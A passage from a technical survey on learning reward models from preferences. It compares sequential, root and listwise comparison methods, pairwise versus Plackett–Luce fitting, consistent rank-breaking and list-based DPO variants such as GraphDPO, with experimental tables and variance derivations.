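The main experiments used two sets of simulated robot tasks, DeepMind Control (DMControl) for locomotion and Meta-World for manipulation. A program replaced the human judge and always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. Hwang and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and the same number of answers. The table shows results for six of the 11 tasks, with standard deviations across seeds. The first three rows show the reward per episode, and the last three show the success rate in percent.

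| Task | Answers | Separate pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 200 | 690 ± 93 | 716 ± 117 | 739 ± 101 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 354 ± 184 | 480 ± 235 | 729 ± 274 |
| Hopper Hop | 4,000 | 26 ± 37 | 37 ± 60 | 100 ± 71 |
| Door Open | 10,000 | 77.9 ± 41.3 | 77.4 ± 40.8 | 97.8 ± 5.0 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 68.4 ± 35.2 | 55.7 ± 48.1 | 88.0 ± 31.0 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31.0 ± 24.7 | 30.8 ± 35.4 | 48.8 ± 41.2 |

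Root comparison had the highest average in all 11 tasks, which would be unlikely if it were no better than separate pairs. The differences on individual tasks are less certain, since its lead over separate pairs exceeds twice the standard error only on Quadruped Walk and Hopper Hop. The paper reports an average improvement of 29.0% in locomotion, but it calculates this from rewards summed across tasks, and Quadruped Walk alone accounts for 63% of the gain.

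Sequential comparison improved locomotion by 10.3% but manipulation by only 1.2%, and it did worse than separate pairs on Door Open, Sweep Into and Hammer. Hwang and colleagues suggest that generalization error may explain the weak manipulation results. Dependent labels could cause this error. However, the largest drop, 12.7 points on Sweep Into, has a standard error of about 19 points and could easily be due to chance.

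In a user study, 35 people also taught a simulated cheetah to run. Five trained it from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 fine-tuned an existing agent with 20. Among those who started from scratch, root comparison raised the reward by 47.7% over separate pairs, and sequential comparison raised it by 38.6%. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 2.20 for separate pairs, 3.00 for sequential comparison and 3.93 for root comparison. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new trajectory with their favorite so far.

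The team then taught a real UR-5 robot arm to place a block at a target, training it in simulation and fine-tuning it with 800 answers per method. The arm succeeded 34.4% of the time with separate pairs, 41.0% with sequential comparison and 50.5% with root comparison. The reward models' accuracy rose in the same order: 75.8%, 80.9% and 84.9%. The paper gives no spread for these figures.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of dependence. Moving from separate pairs to root comparison reduces the number of segments, adds inferred labels, changes the mix of pairs and increases the number of gradient steps. Hwang and colleagues also trained on Quadruped Walk with 100 to 4,000 answers and concluded that the amount of extra data matters more than its dependence. The results suggest that the other changes made up for any harm from dependence in these tasks. To find out whether the inferred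 labels helped, researchers could train a second reward model on only the direct answers from the same chains.

### Inserting segments into a ranked list

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* presents LiRE, a method that infers many more labels per answer. LiRE is for offline learning, in which an agent learns only from stored behavior. It keeps a ranked list of segments and places each new one by binary search. The person compares the new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. If the two segments seem equally good, the search stops and the new segment joins the other's group. LiRE then trains on every pair in the list, including the ties.

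By default, LiRE starts a new list after 100 answers. In the Meta-World experiments, a list held about 47 segments in nine groups, and each answer produced 11.33 pairs on average. SeqRank produced about 2.2 pairs per answer in the same experiments. This is more than its theoretical limit, probably because ties let its runs continue.

The next table compares the methods after 100 answers in a single chain or list. The last column uses the fractional matching weights from the theory of networked examples, where the weights of all comparisons that include a given segment sum to at most 1.

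| Method | Segments | Average number of labels | Independent comparisons, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequential chain | 101 | 143 | 50.5 |
| Root chain | 101 | 192 | 4.7 on average |
| LiRE list | 47 | 1,133 | 23.5 |

The count for the root chain is so low because the winner in every label was the best segment so far at some point. In a random order, few segments are ever the best so far.

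LiRE did best in the experiments despite its low count. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports results for eight Meta-World tasks with six seeds and a simulated judge. With 500 answers, the average success rate was 40% for separate pairs, 50% for SeqRank and 75% for LiRE. Some of this gain comes from a different formula for the choice probability. LiRE uses r(A)/(r(A) + r(B)) with positive rewards, where the Bradley–Terry model would use their exponentials. With LiRE's formula, SeqRank reached 62%. On a sweeping task with 1,000 answers, however, LiRE succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 91% for separate pairs.

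Another experiment comes closer to testing whether dependence does harm. It kept the formula and the total of 500 answers fixed and changed only the number of answers per list. With one answer per list, which is equivalent to separate pairs, the success rate was 37% on a button-pressing task and 70% on a lever-pulling task. With all 500 answers in one list, it was 78% and 99%. Longer lists make the labels more dependent and reduce the number of segments, so any harm from these changes was smaller than the benefit of a longer ranking.

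The low counts are compatible with the high success rates because the counts concern a worst-case guarantee for average loss on new pairs, while the success rates measure what an agent learned from the rewards. An agent can do well with a reward model that separates good behavior from bad but often ranks mediocre segments in the wrong order.

There is little evidence for LiRE from human feedback. One of the paper's authors gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. When all three methods used LiRE's formula, the agent succeeded 43% of the time with separate pairs, 74% with SeqRank and 91% with LiRE.

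### How one wrong answer spreads

A wrong answer produces only one wrong label when pairs are compared separately, but it can produce several when labels are inferred. Among the ten segments in the first table, suppose the person mistakenly prefers the segment with reward 3 to the best so far, which has reward 8. Root comparison then places 3 above all six earlier segments, and four of those labels are wrong because 8, 6, 5 and 4 are all better. When 7 arrives, it is compared with 3 instead of 8, wins, and is also placed above 8. By the end, the one mistake has produced five wrong labels. It has also increased the total number of labels from 26 to 37, because each segment wrongly ranked best adds inferred labels.

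In a binary search, earlier mistakes cause more wrong labels. Suppose a LiRE list has 15 segments with no ties, and a new segment is better than all of them. Placing it takes four answers. If only the first answer is wrong, the new segment lands just below the middle segment, and 8 of its 15 labels are wrong. If only the last answer is wrong, it lands one place too low and has one wrong label. Later segments may then be compared with the misplaced one, which spreads the error further.

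Whether inferred labels are less reliable than direct ones depends on when people make mistakes. Suppose that every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, however clear the difference between the segments. If the answers put A over B and B over C, and all orders of the three were equally likely beforehand, the inferred label "A over C" is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 10% for a direct answer. Suppose instead that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the three segments have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in an unknown order. The inferred label is then wrong 20% of the time, and a direct answer about a random pair is wrong 22% of the time. Inference does better in the second case because people make more mistakes on close pairs, and A and C tend to be further apart than a random pair.

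LiRE's noise test used the less favorable kind of mistake, reversing each preference with the same probability, up to 30%, however far apart the segments were. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of separate pairs. On the lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% noise did better than separate pairs with no noise. The test did not include correlated mistakes, such as those of a person who misunderstands the task.

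Neither method can detect a mistake from its own data. SeqRank's direct answers form a graph with no closed loops, so no answer can contradict the others. LiRE collects only comparisons whose results can't be inferred from its existing list, so its answers can't contradict each other either. A data collector could check for errors by also asking about some pairs whose labels the method has already inferred.

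### When preferences are not transitive

An inferred label can be wrong even if every answer was accurate. Someone may prefer gait A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is steadier, and C to A because it looks more natural. SeqRank would infer "A over C" from the first two answers, but the person would say the opposite. The LiRE paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests building a separate ranked list for each quality.

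Both human and AI judges produce cycles when they compare responses pair by pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that AI judges had non-transitive preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each language model with a baseline model, and that these preferences affected how the models ranked. Asking an AI judge for a whole ranking keeps cycles out of the data. In one procedure from *Voting with the Graph* (2025), the judge ranks all the responses to a prompt at once, and each response gets a reward based on its position, with rewards evenly spaced from 1 for the best to −1 for the worst.

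Statisticians can also drop the assumption of transitivity. The model in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* (2024) gives each pair its own average preference instead of deriving it from two scores. For ten items, this takes 45 parameters, while a model with one reward per item takes only nine, since the zero point is arbitrary. The pairwise model can represent a real cycle, but it gives no grounds for inferring one pair's label from two others.

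### Counting answers when each one decides the next question

Martingales can be used to analyze comparisons that depend on earlier answers. The surprise in an answer is its outcome (1 or 0) minus the true probability that the outcome is 1. Even when earlier answers determine which pair comes next, the expected surprise is zero whatever happened before, provided the judge's new answer is random in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. The running total of these surprises is then a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value.

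Hoeffding's proof can then go through one answer at a time, from the last to the first. Given the past, each surprise lies within a range of length 1, so after N answers

P(average surprise ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²).

This is the same bound as for N independent answers, so neither choosing pairs adaptively nor sharing segments between them weakens it. For a judge with independent errors, 100 answers from SeqRank or LiRE count as 100 observations about the segments in the comparisons. The inferred labels add no observations, because the person's answers "A over B" and "B over C" already determine the label "A over C".

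The accuracy of the rewards also depends on which pairs the method chose, so a martingale bound for surprises is not enough to establish it. An algorithm that keeps comparing the same two segments learns almost nothing about the others. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a system that learns which language model is best for each prompt. In each round, the system receives a new prompt and uses the results so far to pick two models to compare. A model's score is a weighted sum of the prompt's features, with separate weights for each model.

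In the first stage, the system usually picks the model that seems best but sometimes explores others at random. In the second, it uses what it has learned. Lu and colleagues analyze this with martingale inequalities for matrices, because the information from the chosen comparisons forms a matrix that depends on past answers. They also use anti-concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a random quantity falls within a narrow range. They obtain error rates for the weights and show that the estimates are approximately normal, which lets them calculate confidence intervals from the dependent data of both stages. The average shortfall from always picking the best model shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, which is nearly the best possible rate.

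Results of this kind require each new answer to be independent of earlier comparisons, given the pair and the prompt. A judge violates this if their impression of a segment carries over from one comparison to the next. In root comparison, a judge who overrates the current best segment will repeat the error against every new segment, so the differences between actual and expected answers will no longer average out.

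When the judge never errs, as in most of SeqRank's experiments, the randomness comes from the segments instead. For a reward model chosen in advance, the average loss on the direct root comparisons stays close to the average expected loss when a new segment is compared with each successive favorite. That average may differ from the expected loss on two random segments.

### Later methods and rankings from vision-language models

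More recent work focuses as much on choosing comparisons as on inferring labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) groups LiRE with CLARIFY, a 2025 method for finding more informative comparisons, and with OPRL, which picks pairs on which several reward models disagree. Combining OPRL with LiRE improved results on two of three tasks but worsened them on the third. The LiRE paper suggests that OPRL may select too many similar segments that are hard to tell apart. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh present M-AUPO, an algorithm that chooses whole sets of items instead of pairs.

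*ResponseRank* (2025) ranks the comparisons themselves instead of inferring extra labels. It orders them by how strong each preference seems, using outside signals such as how quickly a person answered. It can use comparisons that someone else has already collected, whereas SeqRank and LiRE have to control which pairs people see.

How much these methods save depends on how effort is measured. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which learns rewards from ratings of single trajectories, notes that N comparisons require people to assess twice as many trajectories as N ratings. N answers require 2N new segments with separate pairs, N + 1 with SeqRank, and about N/2 with LiRE, although LiRE shows people the listed segments repeatedly. SeqRank saves more effort if watching new segments takes most of the time, provided people remember the old ones well enough not to watch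 them again.

Hwang and colleagues infer rankings from pairwise answers partly because people find it hard to remember and order many segments at once. Katkuri and colleagues instead ask a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rank whole sets of frames, and discard any reply that is not a valid ranking. One version of their method trains on the whole ranking, and another splits it into pairs. The best version that used whole rankings reached an average success rate of 86% and matched an agent trained on the true reward in a drawer-opening task. One of the two versions had the highest success rate among the preference-based methods in two of the three tasks.

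These rankings don't need inference across separate answers, but their labels are still dependent. The frames come from a buffer that gains only one trajectory of up to 500 steps per round. A query can contain several frames from the same trajectory, and the same frame can appear again in later queries. A hundred trajectories can supply 50,000 frames, but these come from only 100 attempts at the task, most of them by successive versions of the same agent. A dependency graph for this data would have to connect rankings that share a trajectory, even if they have no frame in common.

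## Splitting a ranking into pairs or fitting it whole

To train a reward model on complete rankings, developers can either fit each ranking whole with the Plackett–Luce model or split it into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods recover the true rewards when the Plackett–Luce model is correct, and that fitting the whole ranking is more precise with enough data. The difference in precision is small for the short rankings common in RLHF, and splitting relies on weaker assumptions.

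### Two ways to fit the same ranking

Let r(j) be the reward of the item that a judge puts in place j. The whole-ranking fit looks for the parameters that maximize

Σ_j [r(j) − log Σ_{k ≥ j} exp(r(k))],

added up over all the rankings in the dataset. Each term is the log probability of choosing the item in place j from those the judge has not yet placed. The split fit maximizes

Σ_{j<k} log σ(r(j) − r(k)).

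Fitting a ranking as separate pairs multiplies the pair probabilities as if the labels were independent, so the product is not the probability of the ranking. With four equally good responses, this gives each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/24. The remaining 40/64 of the probability goes to combinations of labels that contain a cycle.

Statisticians call such a product a composite marginal likelihood. The marginal probability for A and B is the chance that A ranks above B, wherever the other items rank. Under the Plackett–Luce model this is the Bradley–Terry probability, so each factor is correct even though the product is not the probability of the full ranking. The true rewards therefore still minimize the expected loss, and the split fit approaches them with enough rankings. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018)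 gives conditions under which the objective has only one maximum, so the fit cannot converge anywhere else.

### Why the variance needs a sandwich formula

Dependence between labels does affect the error bars. Let g be the gradient of the total loss on one ranking, calculated at the true parameters. Let J be the covariance matrix of g, and let Q be the average curvature of the loss, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. With n rankings, the estimate misses the truth by roughly Q⁻¹ times the average of the n gradients. Its covariance matrix is therefore approximately

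Q⁻¹ J Q⁻¹ / n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because J sits between two copies of Q⁻¹. If the labels in a ranking were independent, J would equal Q and the formula would reduce to Q⁻¹/n, which ordinary logistic regression software reports. In a real ranking, J also contains the covariances between labels that share a response. Q has no such terms because the curvature of a sum is found by adding the curvatures of its terms.

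To estimate J, developers can add up the gradients from all the pairs in a ranking, multiply this total by its transpose, and average the result over the rankings. They don't need to know how strongly the labels are correlated, but the rankings have to be independent of one another. If rankings from the same labeler are related, each total should cover all of that labeler's rankings.

### The cost of splitting when all items are equally good

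The formula has a simple solution when n judges rank the same K items, each item has its own reward parameter, and the true rewards are all equal. By symmetry, the estimated reward difference has the same variance for every pair of items. If this variance is written as 2v/n, then v measures the uncertainty left by a single ranking.

Independent labels would give v = 4/K. In the split fit, the gradient for item A depends only on how far A's number of wins is from its expected value of (K−1)/2. Labels that share A have a correlation of 1/3, so the variance of A's wins is

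(K−1)/4 × [1 + (K−2)/3] = (K−1)/4 × (K+1)/3.

The factor (K−1)/4 is the variance for independent labels. Dependence therefore multiplies J by (K+1)/3 and leaves Q unchanged, which gives

v(split) = 4/K × (K+1)/3 = 4(K+1)/(3K).

For the whole-ranking fit, it is easier to count information, the inverse of variance. A choice among m equally good items carries 1 − 1/m units of it. The judge chooses from K items, then from K−1, and so on down to two, so the ranking carries K − H_K units in total, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Only differences between rewards count, so the K rewards have K−1 independent directions in which they can vary. The information spreads evenly over these directions, and

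v(whole) = (K−1)/(K−H_K).

The efficiency of the split fit is v(whole) divided by v(split). The last two columns of the table give the number of independent comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, that would produce the same variance as each fit.

| Items ranked | v if pairs were independent | v, split fit | v, whole fit | Efficiency of splitting | Independent comparisons, split | Independent comparisons, whole |
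|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 93.9% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 1.52 | 1.36 | 89.3% | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 87.5% | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Treating the pairs as independent understates the variance of the split fit by a factor of 1.67 for rankings of four and 3.33 for rankings of nine, which makes the error bars too narrow by factors of 1.3 and 1.8. The loss of efficiency from splitting is a much smaller problem. To match the precision of the whole-ranking fit, a developer who splits rankings needs about 6% more rankings of four or about 14% more rankings of nine. As rankings get longer, efficiency falls toward 75%, so splitting even very long rankings would require only a third more data.

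Efficiency depends somewhat on the rewards. With three equally good items, it is 96%. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, it is 99% for the difference between the best and middle items, 96% for the best and worst, and 93% for the middle and worst. These figures follow from Zhu and colleagues' general variance formulas for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their printed formula for the information in a whole ranking counts each pair of items twice, so the calculations here use half of it.

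A simulation by Zhu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights from a normal distribution and fitted the pairwise and whole-ranking estimators to between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both estimators converged, but the whole-ranking estimator had the smaller error as the data grew, and the gap was wider for rankings of nine items.

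### A bound that gets worse with longer rankings

The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues prove for a limited number of rankings seem to favor splitting. They bound the root mean square error in the predicted reward differences, taken over all the pairs in the dataset. Apart from a regularization term, the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ and have the form

- split fit: C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))
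- whole-ranking fit: C √(K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here d is the number of features, C is a constant, and γ shrinks exponentially as the possible range of rewards widens. The whole-ranking bound has a smaller γ as well as the extra K⁴. Increasing the number of ranked items from two to nine multiplies this bound by about 20, as if ranking more items gave less information about them.

Zhu and colleagues think the K⁴ is an artifact of a loose proof. They treat K as a small constant, since people struggle to compare many items at once, and for constant K the bound shrinks with n at the best possible rate. The case of equal rewards supports their view. The mean square error in reward differences is then 2v/n, which falls from 4/n with two items to 2.6/n with nine when the ranking is fitted whole. The bound is still valid, but it doesn't help in choosing how many items to rank.

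Accurate reward differences on the training pairs also don't ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. This happens because the fit may badly overestimate the rewards of responses that rarely appear in the data. If a pessimistic policy instead subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, its shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Fitting whole rankings does not remove the problem, since a pairwise comparison is itself a ranking of two items.

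### A bound that improves with longer rankings

Lee and colleagues proved a guarantee that improves as judges rank more items. Each of T rounds brings a new prompt, and the M-AUPO algorithm picks up to K responses for a judge to rank. It starts with the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, then adds responses as long as the set's average uncertainty does not fall. After the last round, it outputs a policy. The guarantee limits that policy's shortfall, which is the average difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and the one the policy picks.

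If S_t is the number of responses ranked in round t, the main term in the bound on the shortfall is

(d/T) √(Σ_t 1/S_t),

ignoring logarithms. When every set has K responses, this equals d/√(KT). Earlier bounds for learning from rankings contained a factor of K² or K³ and so became worse as K grew.

The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order d/(K√T). This lower bound differs from the upper bound by a factor of √K, though Lee and colleagues describe the two as nearly matching. Under the upper bound, replacing pairs with rankings of nine cuts the number of rounds needed by a factor of 4.5, but the lower bound does not rule out a 20-fold cut.

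The upper bound is probably closer to the truth. If the features have limited size, each of the K−1 choices in a Plackett–Luce ranking can add only limited information about the weights. The information in a ranking therefore grows at most in proportion to K, as it does when the rewards are equal, and errors usually shrink with the square root of the information. A gain proportional to K would require the roughly K²/2 pairs to be almost as informative as independent ones.

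M-AUPO has one version for each loss, and the split version does slightly better in both theory and simulation. The two versions have the same main term, but a second term, which shrinks like 1/T, is smaller by a factor of K⁴ in the split version. In a simulation with 100 prompts, 100 possible responses and rankings of up to five, the shortfall after 200 rounds was 0.02 with the split loss and 0.04 with the Plackett–Luce loss. This is consistent with the efficiency figures because the two versions also choose different responses to rank. The Plackett–Luce version has to approximate an average over possible rankings when it selects a set, and Lee and colleagues attribute its weaker results to that approximation.

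They then tested the split version on 5,000 prompts from Nectar and 5,000 from a collection of search queries, using an existing reward model in place of human judges. Longer rankings again reduced the shortfall for a given number of rounds. A ranking of seven and a single pair each count as one round, so the results do not show which uses a judge's time better.

### Which pairs developers can leave out

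The split fit converges because each pair enters the data with the right odds. That can fail when developers keep only some of the pairs. Suppose judges rank three items, A, B and C, with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the six orders appear in these proportions out of 105:

| Order | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 40 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

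A finishes above C in 84 cases and below it in 21, which gives the correct odds of 4. If the developers keep only the best and worst item from each ranking, A and C are compared only in the orders ABC and CBA, and the odds are 40 to 5, or 8. If they keep only the top two, A and B are compared only in ABC and BAC, and the odds are 40 to 24, or 5/3, instead of the correct 2. The next table shows the odds for other choices.

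| Pairs kept | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best against each of the others | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom two | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Best against worst | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8 |
| Top two | 1.67 | 1.20 | 2 |
| All neighbors | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |

More data does not correct these errors. A reward model trained on best-against-worst pairs would converge to strengths of 8, 2.4 and 1, which exaggerates the differences. One trained on the top two would converge to 2, 1.2 and 1, which shrinks them. Both still put the items in the right order, but the size of the distortion depends on which other items were in the list, so it would vary from prompt to prompt.

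The top-two odds are wrong because the pair appears only if the other item comes second. If S is the total strength of all the items, then

P(A first, B second) = s(A)/S × s(B)/(S − s(A)),

P(B first, A second) = s(B)/S × s(A)/(S − s(B)).

The strengths in the numerators cancel, and the odds become (S − s(B))/(S − s(A)) = 5/3. Pairing the best item with each of the others imposes no such condition on second place. A and B then form a pair whenever either of them comes first, and the odds of A coming first rather than B are s(A)/s(B).

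Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues turned this into a general test in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. A split is consistent (its estimates converge to the true rewards) if and only if every pair of items has the right odds among the rankings where the split includes that pair. They proved that comparing the item in any one place with everything below it is consistent, because once the judge has placed the items above, the next choice is a fresh Plackett–Luce choice from the rest. Combining consistent splits that have no pairs in common gives another consistent split, which is why using all the pairs works. Comparing just neighboring items works only if all the items are equally good.

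Khetan and Oh (2016) summarize the rule in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*. If a split compares an item with any lower-ranked item, it must compare that item with every lower-ranked item and give those comparisons equal weight. The weight can differ between places in the ranking. Developers could therefore drop all comparisons among the lowest-ranked responses if they suspected that labelers had ordered them carelessly.

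By this rule, the UltraFeedback method of pairing the best response with a random other response is consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, because each of the others is equally likely to be chosen. Pairing the best response with the worst is not consistent.

Dropping pairs also reduces precision, even when the split is consistent. Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated 100 rankings of ten items and used every comparison that involved one of the top k places. Accuracy and running time both increased with k. Their estimator solves linear equations built from the pair counts instead of maximizing a likelihood, which makes it faster than the standard algorithm for fitting whole rankings. With all the pairs, it was at least as accurate as that algorithm on simulated data. The theorem that favors whole rankings applies in the limit of many rankings, so it does not rule out this result in smaller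 samples.

### When the judge gives only part of a ranking

Using all available pairs is safe for full rankings but can fail for partial ones. Suppose judges see A, B and C and name only the worst. Each answer implies two labels, that each of the other two items beats the worst. With the frequencies above, C is the worst in 64 cases and A in 11, so the implied odds of A over C are 5.8 instead of 4. If the judges name only the best, the implied odds are correct. The Plackett–Luce model treats best and worst differently because it describes a judge who chooses from the top down.

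Khetan and Oh handle partial rankings by looking for separators. An item is a separator if the judge has placed every other item above or below it, with at least one below. Comparing each separator with the items below it gives a consistent estimate, and other pairs must be left out. A judge who sorts nine responses into four good and five bad produces 20 pairs but no separators, so none of those pairs would be safe to use.

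An alternative is to fit the partial ranking directly by adding up the probabilities of all the full rankings that agree with it. This avoids the bias, but the number of full rankings can be very large. If the judge reveals only which item came tenth, the sum covers the 9! = 362,880 orders of the nine items above it.

This analysis assumes that the collector decides in advance which parts of the ranking the judge will reveal. In language-model data, however, ties usually arise because labelers declare them when two responses seem about equally good. The shape of the partial ranking then depends on the judge's preferences, a case Khetan and Oh leave to future work.

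### When the Plackett–Luce model is wrong

Fitting whole rankings requires the Plackett–Luce model to describe entire rankings correctly, while splitting each ranking into all its pairs requires only that the pair probabilities be right. Different ranking models can have the same pair probabilities.

A judge could instead work from the bottom up, repeatedly discarding the worst remaining item with probability proportional to exp(−r). This judge's choices between any two items follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the judge puts A above B two-thirds of the time and A above C four-fifths of the time, just as the top-down judge does. But the full rankings occur with different frequencies. For example, the order BAC has probability 20/105, compared with 24/105 for the top-down judge.

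With unlimited data from the bottom-up judge, the split fit still recovers strengths of 4, 2 and 1, while the whole-ranking fit converges to about 3.67, 1.85 and 1. The whole-ranking fit therefore understates the difference in reward between A and C by 0.09. This bias is small, since the split fit would need about 650 rankings of these three items to bring its standard error for that difference down to 0.09. In small datasets, random error matters more than this kind of bias, but only the random error shrinks as the data grow.

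The bottom-up judge also changes which partial splits give the correct odds. Comparing the best item with each of the others now gives odds of 5.8 for A over C, while comparing the worst item with each of the others gives the correct value of 4. Using all the pairs gives the correct odds for both judges.

Zhao and Xia reach a similar conclusion for random utility models with independent noise. If the noise has a symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution, they recommend using all the pairs, weighted equally regardless of the items' places in the ranking. For the Plackett–Luce model, they recommend the place-by-place splits described above, which include using all the pairs equally. Developers can also give some pairs of items more weight than others, as long as "A over B" has the same weight as "B over A". Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking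 Models via Rank-Breaking*, also studied which splits are consistent for a range of ranking models and gave a condition under which only one split is consistent.

Splitting also saves a lot of computation when the noise is normally distributed. The probability of a whole ranking is then an integral over all K items with no simple formula, while the probability for one pair takes a single evaluation of the normal distribution. In simulations with normal noise, Zhao and Xia's split method was faster and more accurate than an earlier method based on pair counts.

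Splitting offers less protection when the pair probabilities themselves depart from the Bradley–Terry model, for example because judges have cyclic preferences or the data mix groups with different tastes. No set of rewards is then correct. The split fit converges to the rewards that best predict pairwise labels, as measured by cross-entropy, and the whole-ranking fit converges to those that best predict rankings. If developers will judge the reward model by how well it predicts pairwise preferences, the split fit optimizes for that more directly.

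It is hard to tell from real rankings which fit comes closer to people's preferences, because nobody knows the true rewards. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tried both methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the Plackett–Luce model fits poorly. The whole-ranking fit did better than the all-pairs split, the opposite of what they found in simulations. But they measured accuracy against the whole-ranking fit to all 5,000 rankings, which favored that method. Predicting the choices of people left out of the fit would have been a fairer test.

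### Training language models on whole lists

The same choice arises in methods that skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference data and defines the reward of a response y through the model's own probabilities:

s(y) = β [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)].

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y, π_ref(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. The DPO loss for a pair is the usual pairwise cross-entropy with s as the reward. For longer lists, PRO uses the Plackett–Luce loss, and LiPO uses a pairwise loss with weights that depend on the ranking.

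Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, developed GraphDPO for lists with many ties. Its loss compares each response i with all the responses ranked strictly below it:

−log [exp(s(i)) / (exp(s(i)) + Σ_{k below i} exp(s(k)))].

GraphDPO averages these terms over every response ranked above at least one other. If there are no ties, the terms are the factors of the Plackett–Luce probability, so the method is equivalent to fitting the whole ranking. With only two responses, it is ordinary DPO.

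In one example from the paper, a model writes eight programs for the same task. Two pass all the tests, three pass 60% of them and three pass none. Of the 28 possible pairs, 21 contain programs from different levels. GraphDPO compares each program in the middle level with the three that failed everything, but never with the other two in its own level. PRO would have to order tied programs arbitrarily and train on that order.

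When a ranking has ties, the GraphDPO loss is no longer the probability of that ranking. If a judge names only the worst of A, B and C, the loss compares A with C and B with C, the same pairs that gave odds of 5.8 instead of 4. Liu and colleagues call the loss a surrogate and do not claim that it recovers the true rewards in general. Recovering them matters less for mathematics and programming, where the aim is to make correct answers more likely and there may be no graded preference to estimate.

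The GraphDPO experiments used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and a set of programming tasks, APPS. The models had 4 billion parameters, and every preference-based method used eight responses per prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over several training runs.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
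| PRO | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

GraphDPO also beat the best of the other methods in the study by 1.1 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on MATH-500 and 4.0 on APPS. Adding a verified solution to each list raised GraphDPO's scores to 92.8%, 88.9% and 73.8%.

These gains are large compared with the spread between runs, but most of them probably come from the treatment of ties. Answers in GSM8K and MATH-500 are either right or wrong, so there is no long ranking to exploit. A further experiment on GSM8K varied the number of responses per prompt. With two responses, PRO reached 86.7% and GraphDPO 88.8%, a gap more than half the size of the 3.7-point gap at eight responses. The two losses are identical for a pair with a clear winner, so with two responses they can differ only when both answers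 are right or both are wrong. However, this experiment used only one training run for each setting.

APPS provides more ranking information because programs can pass some of the tests. GraphDPO improved on the untrained model by 16.8 points on prompts with few levels, 25.9 points on those with three, and 36.2 points on those with four or more. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the deeper rankings. But the last group contained only 13 prompts, and a comparison with the untrained model cannot separate the effect of GraphDPO's loss from the effect of training in general.

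The study does not settle whether splitting lists into pairs is worse than fitting them whole. Its DPO baseline used only one best-against-worst pair from each list. PRO, which used the whole list, beat that baseline by 1.8 points on GSM8K but showed no clear advantage on MATH-500 or APPS. The rankings also came from checking answers and running tests, so they contain little of the random judgment error that underlies the efficiency figures for noisy judges. A direct test would train DPO on every untied pair from the same eight responses and compare it with GraphDPO.

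## Which comparisons to collect: more prompts, more responses or more links

Comparisons that share nothing are the most independent, but they don't place all their items on a common scale. Suppose one person prefers A to B and another prefers C to D. Adding 10 to the rewards of A and B leaves both Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so the two labels don't indicate whether A is better than C. A comparison between B and C would link the two pairs.

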